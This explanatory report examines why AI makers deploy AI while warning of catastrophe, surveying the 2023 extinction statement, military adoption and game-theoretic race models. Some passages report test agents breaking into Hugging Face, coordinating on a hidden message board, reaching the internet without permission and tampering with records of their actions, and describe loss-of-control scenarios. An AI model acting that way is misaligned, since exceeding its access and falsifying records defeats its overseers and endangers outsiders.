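# Why AI is built into weapons and consumer products despite warnings of catastrophe

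## The warnings, the deployments and the proposed explanations

Companies and governments are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into chatbots, phones, office software, military networks and weapons. Some leaders of this work have also warned publicly of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI could bring about mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or something worse. Observers disagree about why the same organisations issue these warnings and deploy AI. Some point to commercial or military rivalry, some point to the benefits the makers expect, and some doubt that the makers believe their own warnings.

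### The 2023 statement and what came after it

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

The signatories included the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, and scientists at Chinese and Russian institutions. The list therefore included people on opposing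 sides of most of the current commercial and national rivalries over AI. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post that announced the sentence, noted that executives of one large company, Meta, had not signed.

The signatories of the one-sentence May statement named no mechanism or remedy, and signing it did not commit them to stop or delay anything. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas.

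Signing the extinction warning and selling AI products could also seem compatible in 2023. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Amodei did not think in 2023 that slowing down made much sense, because that year's models could not work coherently as autonomous agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. On that view, the warning concerned later systems, so releasing a 2023 chatbot did not contradict it.

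Amodei has since given up that position. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI ...". *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports the essay and the replies to it. Altman and Musk agreed the same day, and Hassabis, by Sharma's account, called the essay the "right path forward". Amodei asked for slower gains in capability, with the extra time spent on safeguards, but did not ask companies to stop training models. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

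### How widely people use the technology

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported that Cameron Stanley, the chief AI officer of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), said on 23 September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models.

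Neither figure is a count of weapons. The tasks OpenAI lists for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil are mostly desk work, such as summarising policy documents, drafting contracts and filling in compliance checklists, with some planning and mission support. Stanley also spoke of AI in intelligence, logistics and warfighting, but the number of GenAI.mil users is poor evidence of how much AI is built into weapons.

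Government officials who never accepted the warning do not contradict themselves when they deploy AI. Stanley granted that any technology carries risks but called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach, and President Trump has dismissed the concerns as exaggerated. The tension between warning and deployment is sharpest for companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose leaders signed the statement and which now supply models to both the public and the armed forces.

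### Terms

A general-purpose model is an AI model that a developer trains once and people then use for many tasks, such as drafting letters, finding faults in computer programs and translating contracts. Deployment means making an AI system available for real use, whether in a product, a military network or a weapon. For example, the Pentagon deployed Google's Gemini on its unclassified networks in December 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2026). Dual-use technology serves civilian and military purposes with little change. ChatGPT is dual-use because a clerk at an insurance company and a clerk at an army depot can use it for the same kind of summary.

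Three further terms come from economics and the study of international relations. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides, as when a factory saves money by dumping waste into a river and the town downstream pays to clean its water. In a collective action problem, each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. In the usual example, every fishing boat gains by catching more, but the stock collapses and all the crews earn less than they would have under a shared limit.

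Externalities and collective action problems are easily confused, but they need different remedies. A company with no competitors can still impose an externality, and a law that makes it pay for the damage may be enough to change its behaviour. In a collective action problem, the people making the decisions are among those harmed. Each may want to hold back but not do so unless the others do too, so they need a way to bind one another.

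A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. If a state moves missiles to its border to deter an invasion, its neighbour may think it is preparing to invade, and move missiles of its own. Both can end up closer to war even if neither wants one.

### Which catastrophes the warnings concern

Loss of control is the possibility closest to the wording of the 2023 statement. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is a summary from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. It uses the term for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, named three conditions for it: a goal that the system's makers did not intend, the capability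 to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. All three came together in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. People stopped that incident. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. Amodei went further in his September essay. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a disaster would still be far short of extinction.

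A person or group could misuse a model that works exactly as its developer designed it, for example to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that before several releases in 2025, developers ran tests that neither established nor ruled out that the new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers added safeguards and released the models.

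The third kind is escalation between armed states. Suppose two navies rely on AI to interpret radar tracks, each system classes the other side's manoeuvre as an attack, and the commanders have minutes to disagree with it. The harm would come from speed and mutual fear, even though no one had misused the systems and both remained under human orders. The Center for AI Safety also warned in 2023 that AI in warfare could be "extremely harmful", giving new chemical weapons and aerial combat as examples, according to The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023).

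The documented harms from AI are everyday ones rather than catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds car crashes and biased decisions about hiring and lending, and sorts harms by how many people suffer and whether humanity can recover. Local harms affect thousands or hundreds of thousands of people. "Catastrophic" harms affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, but recovery is possible. "Existential" harms are permanent. The 2023 statement concerned existential harm, while catastrophic risk in the broader sense includes both catastrophic and existential harm.

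After a crash or a fraud, victims sue, regulators investigate and companies change the product. Developers can learn from such failures, even if late, but nobody could learn from extinction. A company's good record with everyday harms is therefore weak evidence that it judges the larger risk soundly.

### Seven explanations

Grey and Segerie treat competitive pressure, corporate indifference and coordination failures as "amplifiers", conditions that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. Several of the proposed explanations are in effect claims about which amplifier matters most, while others concern what the people in charge believe.

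- Rivalry between firms. A company releases early because a competitor would otherwise take its customers; Hassabis has warned that such "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Companies that cut testing short when a rival was about to release would support this, and a company with no close rival that released just as hastily would count against it.

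- Rivalry between states. Governments want military AI because they expect their adversaries to have it, which is Stanley's argument about China. Amodei shares part of it: in January 2026, Semafor reported, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Military programmes that grow in answer to an adversary's would be evidence for this explanation, while programmes that officials justify by savings and convenience alone would weaken it.

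- Dual-use technology. Civilian customers pay for the development of a general-purpose model, and an army can then adopt it at little extra cost, without anyone having set out to build a military system. The explanation gains if armed forces run much the same models as the public, and loses if the systems that matter in combat come from separate, purpose-built programmes.

- No binding agreement. Developers would hold back if a law or treaty held their rivals back too. Evidence for this would be restraint that lasts under enforceable rules and fades under voluntary pledges; developers who lobby against such rules would be evidence that they did not want to be bound.

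- Sincere belief that the benefits exceed the risks. The makers may expect cures, wealth and scientific progress large enough to justify some chance of disaster. Internal papers that weigh the two and come out where the public statements do would support this, and papers that rate the danger much higher than the company admits would tell against it.

- Harm that falls on others. The company collects the revenue, and most of the damage would land on people who never bought anything from it. If developers grow more careful once the law makes them pay for harm, this explanation gains; if they already accept large losses to protect strangers, it fails.

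- Warnings that are not meant. Talk of extinction may serve as advertising for a product so powerful that it frightens its makers. Private remarks that make light of the danger would support the charge, and warnings that cost the speaker money or a career would count against it.

These explanations can all be true, and some depend on others. Rivalry between firms would do much less harm if a law set the same limits for all of them. The order of cause and effect is also in dispute. Max Tegmark, who founded the AI risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had stalled regulation for years and were therefore to blame for the race. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, puts more weight on the slowness of political institutions, which have had to keep up with a technology that went in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the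 code at the leading developers.

The externality argument holds only in a weaker form, because an AI that killed everyone would kill its developers too. Someone who weighs their own rewards against only the danger to their own life still ignores the danger to several billion other people. Ethics Unwrapped repeats an anecdote of this kind about a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%. Asked how he could go on building it, he answered that in the meantime he got "to have a nice house and car". He may have been joking, and one man's answer proves nothing about an industry, but it shows that a person can believe AI is this dangerous and keep building it without any pressure from a rival.

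One proposed explanation is that the warnings are insincere. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy on the day it was published, and Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay as partly a "positioning statement". Insincerity is more plausible for a chief executive with a product to sell than for Coxon, who resigned, or the university scientists who signed the 2023 statement. A warning that is good for business can also be honest.

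### What the evidence can show about motives

A mathematical model can show that a developer who fears disaster would still do best to release a system, given certain payoffs, but not that real executives face those payoffs or reason that way. Experiments record how people act under chosen incentives, but volunteers who play for small sums do not run AI companies. Company documents and military strategy papers contain their writers' stated reasons, which may have been chosen with investors, voters or courts in mind. Sales figures and contracts measure the size of the reward but not whether it influenced anyone, and surveys collect beliefs that respondents lose nothing by stating. Giving up a contract or a job is stronger evidence of what someone believes, although it can also improve their reputation.

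## Models of when competing firms release a risky product

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that must each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. Both firms know the odds of a catastrophe and choose the option with the higher expected profit. Under some conditions, both release early even though each would earn more if both waited.

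### One firm without a rival

The model begins with a single firm and two periods. The product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns the firm 1 per period, and all other amounts are multiples of that profit. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe in the period the firm releases it. Society suffers harm D, and the firm pays part of it, L, as liability.

A firm that releases in period 1 learns for certain whether its product is safe, and withdraws an unsafe one before period 2. A firm that waits can test in the meantime. The test never condemns a safe product but catches an unsafe one only with probability β, so a clean result leaves some doubt. If δ is the weight of period 2 relative to period 1, the firm's expected payoffs are:

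- release now: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL
- test first, and release only after a clean result: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

If the firm expects a profit in period 1, meaning that (1 − λ) exceeds λL, it releases the product at once. It may also do so when it expects a loss in period 1, because public use reveals whether the product is safe, while a test only reduces the uncertainty. When the two periods count equally, a test that catches fewer than half of all unsafe products doesn't affect the decision, and the firm releases either immediately or never.

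Consumers also gain from a safe product, by an amount C that the firm does not collect. The firm's choice always matches society's if D/L = 1 + C, which means that the firm pays the same share of the total harm as it receives of the total benefit. For example, if consumers gain 2 for every 1 of profit, the firm receives a third of the total benefit and should pay a third of the total harm. If it pays less, it releases products too readily, and if it pays more, it holds back products that people would be better off having.

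A developer could probably pay for only a very small part of the damage from a real AI catastrophe, so even a monopolist might release a product far too early. A hasty release therefore does not prove that firms are racing.

### A simplified example with two firms

This example uses invented numbers and a simpler set-up than the paper's. Two firms use the same technology, so their products are either both safe, with probability 0.8, or both unsafe. A firm that releases in period 1 earns 5 if the product is safe and pays 22 if it is not, so its expected loss is 0.4 (0.2 × 22 − 0.8 × 5). If the product is safe, the market in period 2 is worth 10. A firm that released alone in period 1 keeps 80% of that market. Otherwise the two firms split it equally.

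- If both wait, each expects 0.8 × 5 = 4.
- If one releases alone, it expects −0.4 + 0.8 × 8 = 6, and its rival expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.
- If both release, each expects −0.4 + 0.8 × 5 = 3.6.

A firm that expects its rival to wait can get 6 by releasing and 4 by waiting. If it expects the rival to release, it can get 3.6 by releasing and 1.6 by waiting, so it releases in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and each gets 3.6, when each could have had 4 if both had waited. A single firm that owned the whole market would have waited, because its expected payoff would be 8 from waiting and 7.6 from releasing.

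Suppose the firm's liability is L instead of 22. If its rival waits, the firm gets 10.4 − 0.2L by releasing and 4 by waiting. If its rival releases, it gets 8 − 0.2L by releasing and 1.6 by waiting. In both cases, waiting is better only when L exceeds 32. But both firms would be better off if both waited whenever L exceeds 20. Between 20 and 32, they are therefore in a race to the bottom, in which rivals give up safety because the others do or may. Below 20, both gain from early release, and only outsiders have reason to object.

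### What a first mover gains

The outcome also depends on the 80/20 split. With liability at 22, the expected loss in period 1 is so small that early release is the better choice if a lone first mover keeps just over 55% of the later market. Early release of a more dangerous product would require a bigger lead. Choi and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to user data, switching costs and AI that speeds up AI research.

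Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, especially on rare requests that its staff could not foresee, and a better model attracts more users. Hagiu and Wright argue, however, that this loop is weaker when rivals can obtain similar data, or when more data soon stops helping.

The evidence on switching costs is mixed. In interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one man said he stayed with Google's Gemini for his hobbies because it already knew he was crazy about birds and he did not want to teach another assistant. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, and found that small groups of early users stay with the model that first solved their problem. But in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6% of the 170 active users used just one assistant, and the average was nearly three.

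*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found even less loyalty, with only about 5% of the people who tried a model still using it in the twelfth week. That figure exaggerates how easily developers lose customers, because it counts a move to the same company's next model as a departure. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that when Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, most of the users who switched to it came from the previous Sonnet. Developers are also making it easier to leave their rivals. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to bring over a chat history from ChatGPT or Claude, and Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes a similar tool from Anthropic.

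ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, is the obvious case for testing the model, but the following figures don't show what share OpenAI would have had if it had released ChatGPT later, which is the comparison the model requires. ChatGPT's share of assistant users fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* (2026). Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts its share of web traffic at about 53%, down from 76% a year earlier. Yet it had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to an estimate in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Its share of sessions may be higher than its share of users because people who use several chatbots open ChatGPT far more often than the others.

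AI that speeds up AI research may give the largest advantage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the gain from coding agents at more than twofold, though some METR colleagues dispute this.

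But a developer does not have to release a model to use it for research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use such systems internally first. The research advantage is a much stronger reason to build the next model quickly than to sell it before the tests are finished.

### Fear of missing out

In the simplified example, each firm bears the full gain or loss of period 1, whatever its rival does. Choi and colleagues assume instead that two firms that release together share the customers, profit and liability, so releasing costs a firm less if its rival releases too. With this change to the example, a firm still prefers to wait once L exceeds 32 if its rival waits, but if its rival releases, it prefers to follow until L reaches 44.

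When L = 40, each firm expects 4 if both wait, and a firm that released alone would get only 2.4. If both release, each expects 2, and a firm that waited alone would get only 1.6. Both outcomes are stable, so the firms may end up in the worse one just because each expects the other to release. The paper calls this a race driven by fear of missing out, and finds that it greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms release too early.

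The two kinds of race require different agreements. At L = 40, one firm's credible promise to wait would be enough, because its rival would then want to wait too. At L = 22, the rival would respond by releasing alone, so only an agreement that binds both firms would help.

### Risk, similar technologies and the quality of tests

For their general results, Choi and colleagues set a firm's liability equal to its profit and weigh the two periods equally. They study only products that are more likely than not to be unsafe, since both firms would gain from releasing safer ones early. The percentages below depend on these assumptions and are not estimates for real AI. If a lone first mover keeps 80% of the market, a race to the bottom can occur when the risk is between 50% and about 62%. Between about 62% and 73%, too few firms may release in period 1. These distortions appear only for some combinations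 of test quality and similarity between the products. Above about 73%, neither firm releases in period 1, which is also what they would choose if they decided jointly.

Greater danger thus discourages racing only because the firm expects losses of its own. If the harm to others grows but the firm's own losses do not, its behaviour stays the same.

Similar technologies make a race more likely. When two products can fail independently, a cautious firm may see its rival drop out and take the whole market. Products built alike will probably both turn out safe, so the firms will compete in period 2, when the first mover's lead is worth most. In the example, independent products would lower the liability needed to stop the race from 32 to 29.6. The effect is modest, but it matters because many developers now build on similar models and methods.

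Better testing does not necessarily help. The example assumes a perfect test, but the firms still race because the reward for being first has nothing to do with information. If tests are poor, public release may be the only way to find out whether a product is safe, so early release can benefit both firms. Assuming identical technologies, an 80% share for the first mover, and the paper's settings for liability and time, firms can race when tests catch more than about 79% of unsafe products and can wait too long when tests catch fewer.

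### Why firms sometimes wait too long

Choi and colleagues find that competition can slow the release of a risky product, because a firm can let its rival take the risk and learn from the result. The simple story of an AI race, in which competition always speeds up release, leaves out this effect.

Suppose a safe product earns 1,000 per period and an unsafe one costs the firm 1,000. The firms' technologies are identical, the chance that they are unsafe is 63%, and tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products. A lone first mover again keeps 80% of the later market. By the paper's formulas, each firm expects about 55 if both release and 47 if both wait. A firm that releases alone expects 36, while the rival that waits expects 74. So, in the reverse of the earlier example, each firm waits whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both released.

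Firms can also wait too long when their technologies have nothing in common and being first brings little advantage. A firm then holds back because its rival may fail and leave the market to it.

This waiting is excessive only from the shareholders' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that if the possible harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society is better off when neither firm releases in period 1. Their two-firm comparison leaves out the option of never releasing the product, which would be best for society if the test is imperfect and the catastrophe is large enough.

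The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which rivalry looks more uniformly harmful. Firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and the more rivals a firm has, the larger the share it puts into speed. Choi and colleagues leave out such spending decisions, and their firms don't differ in size or in how much they care about safety. They do allow for price competition in an appendix, and in the race case they work through there, a small fall in profit per customer widens the range of conditions that lead to a race.

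### Whether an unsafe product can be withdrawn

The most doubtful assumption is that a firm can end the harm by withdrawing an unsafe product after one period. This is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but false for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot delete other people's copies. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might also keep running outside their operators' computers and become hard to contain.

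If a product can't be withdrawn after release, a single firm no longer gains anything from learning that it is unsafe, according to the paper. Two rivals may also become more cautious if they have to pay for the continuing harm. In the example, both firms would wait if an unsafe product cost its maker 66 in total. But if bankruptcy capped that cost at 22, they would release as before, and the public would bear the rest. Whether withdrawal is possible therefore affects the size of the disaster more than it affects the firms' decisions.

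The model also assumes that an unsafe product always causes a catastrophe in the period it is released, so one period without a catastrophe proves that the product is safe. But a real AI system might do no serious harm for a year and then help someone build a weapon.

Testing also does no damage in the model. But the Hugging Face break-in began as a test. According to Chan and colleagues, the roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A developer that delays release to test may still put outsiders at risk.

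In the model, two unsafe products do no more total harm than one, because harm depends on market share. This assumption may be reasonable for faulty advice or fraud, but not for an engineered pandemic, which a single user of the less popular product could start. Fear of missing out depends partly on the same assumption, because it arises when a second release halves the first firm's share of the harm.

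Real developers can also release a model in stages. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) examines a developer that gives people who defend computer systems access to a new model before anyone else. Defenders need the head start because they must build and test a repair for a flaw that an attacker only has to exploit. Early access for defenders was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of the simulated cases, though the simulations rest on elicited estimates. Developers may therefore be able to avoid some of the conflict between releasing and waiting, at least for cyberattacks.

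### Liability and regulation

Choi and colleagues would first set liability using the same ratio as for a single firm, so that the firms' joint interest matches society's. This does not end the race. In the example, a bill of 25 is enough to make waiting better for the two firms together, yet they still release. Lawmakers could raise the bill above 32, or above 44 to rule out fear of missing out as well, but they might also deter releases that would do more good than harm.

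Liability deters a firm only if the firm expects to pay. If each firm in the example owned assets of 25, a legal liability of 50 would not stop it, because it could pay at most 25. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

Liability is least convincing as a deterrent when the risk is extinction. In another model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large enough private liability stops firms from deploying unsafe AI. The paper concedes that nobody could enforce the liability after an existential disaster, but maintains that it would still deter firms beforehand. This is hard to accept unless firms have to pay something in advance, for instance through compulsory insurance, because they have no reason to fear a penalty that nobody would be left to collect.

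As a second step, Choi and colleagues propose weakening the first-mover advantage and making AI systems less alike. Governments could support open-weight models, which give customers an alternative to the leader's product, and provide university researchers with computing power and data to try other approaches. Supporting open-weight models may reduce the reward for being first, but it conflicts with the paper's own assumption about withdrawal, because no one can recall these models if they prove unsafe.

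Choi and colleagues doubt that governments can do much about either cause, especially where fear of missing out drives the race. In such cases they favour direct rules based on an assessment of risk, such as the European Union's AI Act. A ban on releasing a product before it passes its tests would bind both firms, whether or not they could pay for a catastrophe, but it would not bind a competitor in another country. Choi and colleagues accept that international competition makes such rules difficult to introduce, and suggest that the United States and China may have to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

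## Models of rivals who share the risk of a disaster

In Choi and colleagues' release model, a firm pays for the harm that its own product does. In other models, if any developer loses control of a powerful system, its rivals lose everything too. These models address how fast developers build more capable AI, not whether they put a finished model into a phone or a weapon. The shared danger gives every developer a reason to be careful, but in most of these models it does not reliably stop the race.

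### Capability, safety and enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

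A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by a gap Δ and working at safety s. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if

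s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing the race. It settles at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than that. With a gap of 0.2:

- an enmity of 1 gives a safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster
- an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety of 0.4 and a 60% chance
- an enmity of 0.2 gives complete safety and no disaster

In the middle case, the follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it doesn't try to overtake the leader. To overtake, it would have to cut its safety below 0.2, and it would then get no more than 0.2, so it doesn't try.

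For their general results, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team gains by dropping precautions. For an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
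| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but they can make it less likely when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ (the importance of capability) of 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and five teams are seldom all weak.

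The researchers were surprised to find that teams are most careful when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts corners. But more knowledge can also reduce the danger. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public, because a leader can then see when it has room to be careful. Later work also found that changes in who knows what can help rivals cooperate. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on this.

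### Stopping when the other side may not notice

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once and never respond to what a rival does. Real developers say their choice depends on their rivals. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and try to work out where the difficulty lies.

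The model has two firms that develop AI at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

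If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is the point where it would stop if it assumed, too optimistically, that its rival would make no further progress. At the upper limit, the rate at which development raises the firm's profit has fallen to the rate at which disaster threatens to wipe that profit out. Even a firm certain of pulling ahead would go no further, so a firm that stops there can count on its rival to stop too. With one of the paper's sets of illustrative values, the lower limit is about 1.9 units of development and the upper limit is about 3.5.

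That guarantee weakens if firms take time to notice that a rival has stopped. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses business to a competitor that is still improving, and the disaster may still happen. If the delay is too long, racing until the disaster comes is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, though both firms stopping may remain an equilibrium too. If the delay is short enough, the race ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would rather stop second, so they overshoot the ceiling while each waits for the other. The expected overshoot is smaller when the delay is shorter.

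In one worked example, a joint stop is worth 10 to each firm, racing to the end is worth about 1.2, and stopping without the rival ever finding out is worth about 0.7. Because a joint stop is worth so much more, endless racing sustains itself only once the rival takes an average of 15 periods to learn of a stop, even though the disaster would come after one period on average. On these numbers, slow news alone is a minor obstacle to a joint stop.

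Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news can even hurt, because a firm then loses less by racing until its rival has demonstrably stopped. In the same example, if each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, an immediate joint stop is possible when news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive. Between 2.3 and 0.6 periods, both firms race to the end, and below 0.6 stopping becomes possible again. The dangerous interval disappears once each firm puts the chance above about 12%.

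### Slowing down together

Real companies can pause development and start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by letting two firms change their speed at any time, up to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. The firms run no risk while the more capable model stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that threshold there is a risk, which may grow as the model moves further past it. "Pacing" means keeping level with the threshold.

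Whether firms can pace without a government to make them depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead:

- If the danger is low, they cannot, because either firm would earn more by racing, whatever its rival did.
- In a middle range, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
- If the danger is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

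In an example from the middle range, two evenly matched firms would each get 0.40 if both paced and about 0.34 if both raced. But against a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down first and 0.345 if it races at once. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing.

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may learn of a breach late. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if this lag is short. With the same values and a constant risk beyond the threshold, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.6 periods. In that time, a cheating firm could build a hidden lead that raises its profit by 84%. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators, such as METR, who work inside a company and could report on its unreleased models.

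The weak point is the assumption that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and agree on it. Real developers dispute how much risk a given AI model carries, and each has a commercial reason to judge its own model safe.

### A prize that nobody should want

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each added rival pushes the firms further from safety towards speed, so above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

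Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 0.4 probability of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20. Otherwise, the winner gains 10 and the others get nothing. Even a firm certain to win would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. One of four equally matched firms expects −6.5 if it takes part. If it leaves and the others carry on at the same risk, it expects −8, because the catastrophe would still affect it. So it stays in, although it would get 0 if nobody built AGI.

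Such a firm could sincerely warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on AGI. In the University of Chicago's account of the paper, Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support common rules out of self-interest, because the rules relieve them of the pressure to keep up. The model doesn't show that any real market has passed the critical size.

The effect of restricting resources such as computing power also depends on the number of competitors. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. But when there are few competitors, extra resources can lower the risk of catastrophe, because firms spend part of them on safety. In that case, limits on computing power could make AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

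### Gan's estimate of what rivalry costs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race, but its main inputs are illustrative and come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from data. In the scenario, a "takeoff" begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

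In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research (5%) and research on more capable models. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of it into capability research, and sets the strength of competition so that they choose to, so the 18-month takeoff under racing is also an assumption. Gan then calculates that under a common rule that maximised their joint profit, the same labs would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the risk would still be 47%.

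The difference comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for waiting. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the risk added up over the takeoff, by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab demands a reduction of 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 points come from impatience for profit, 0.5 from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the other two, and about 7.5 from the better odds of winning the market.

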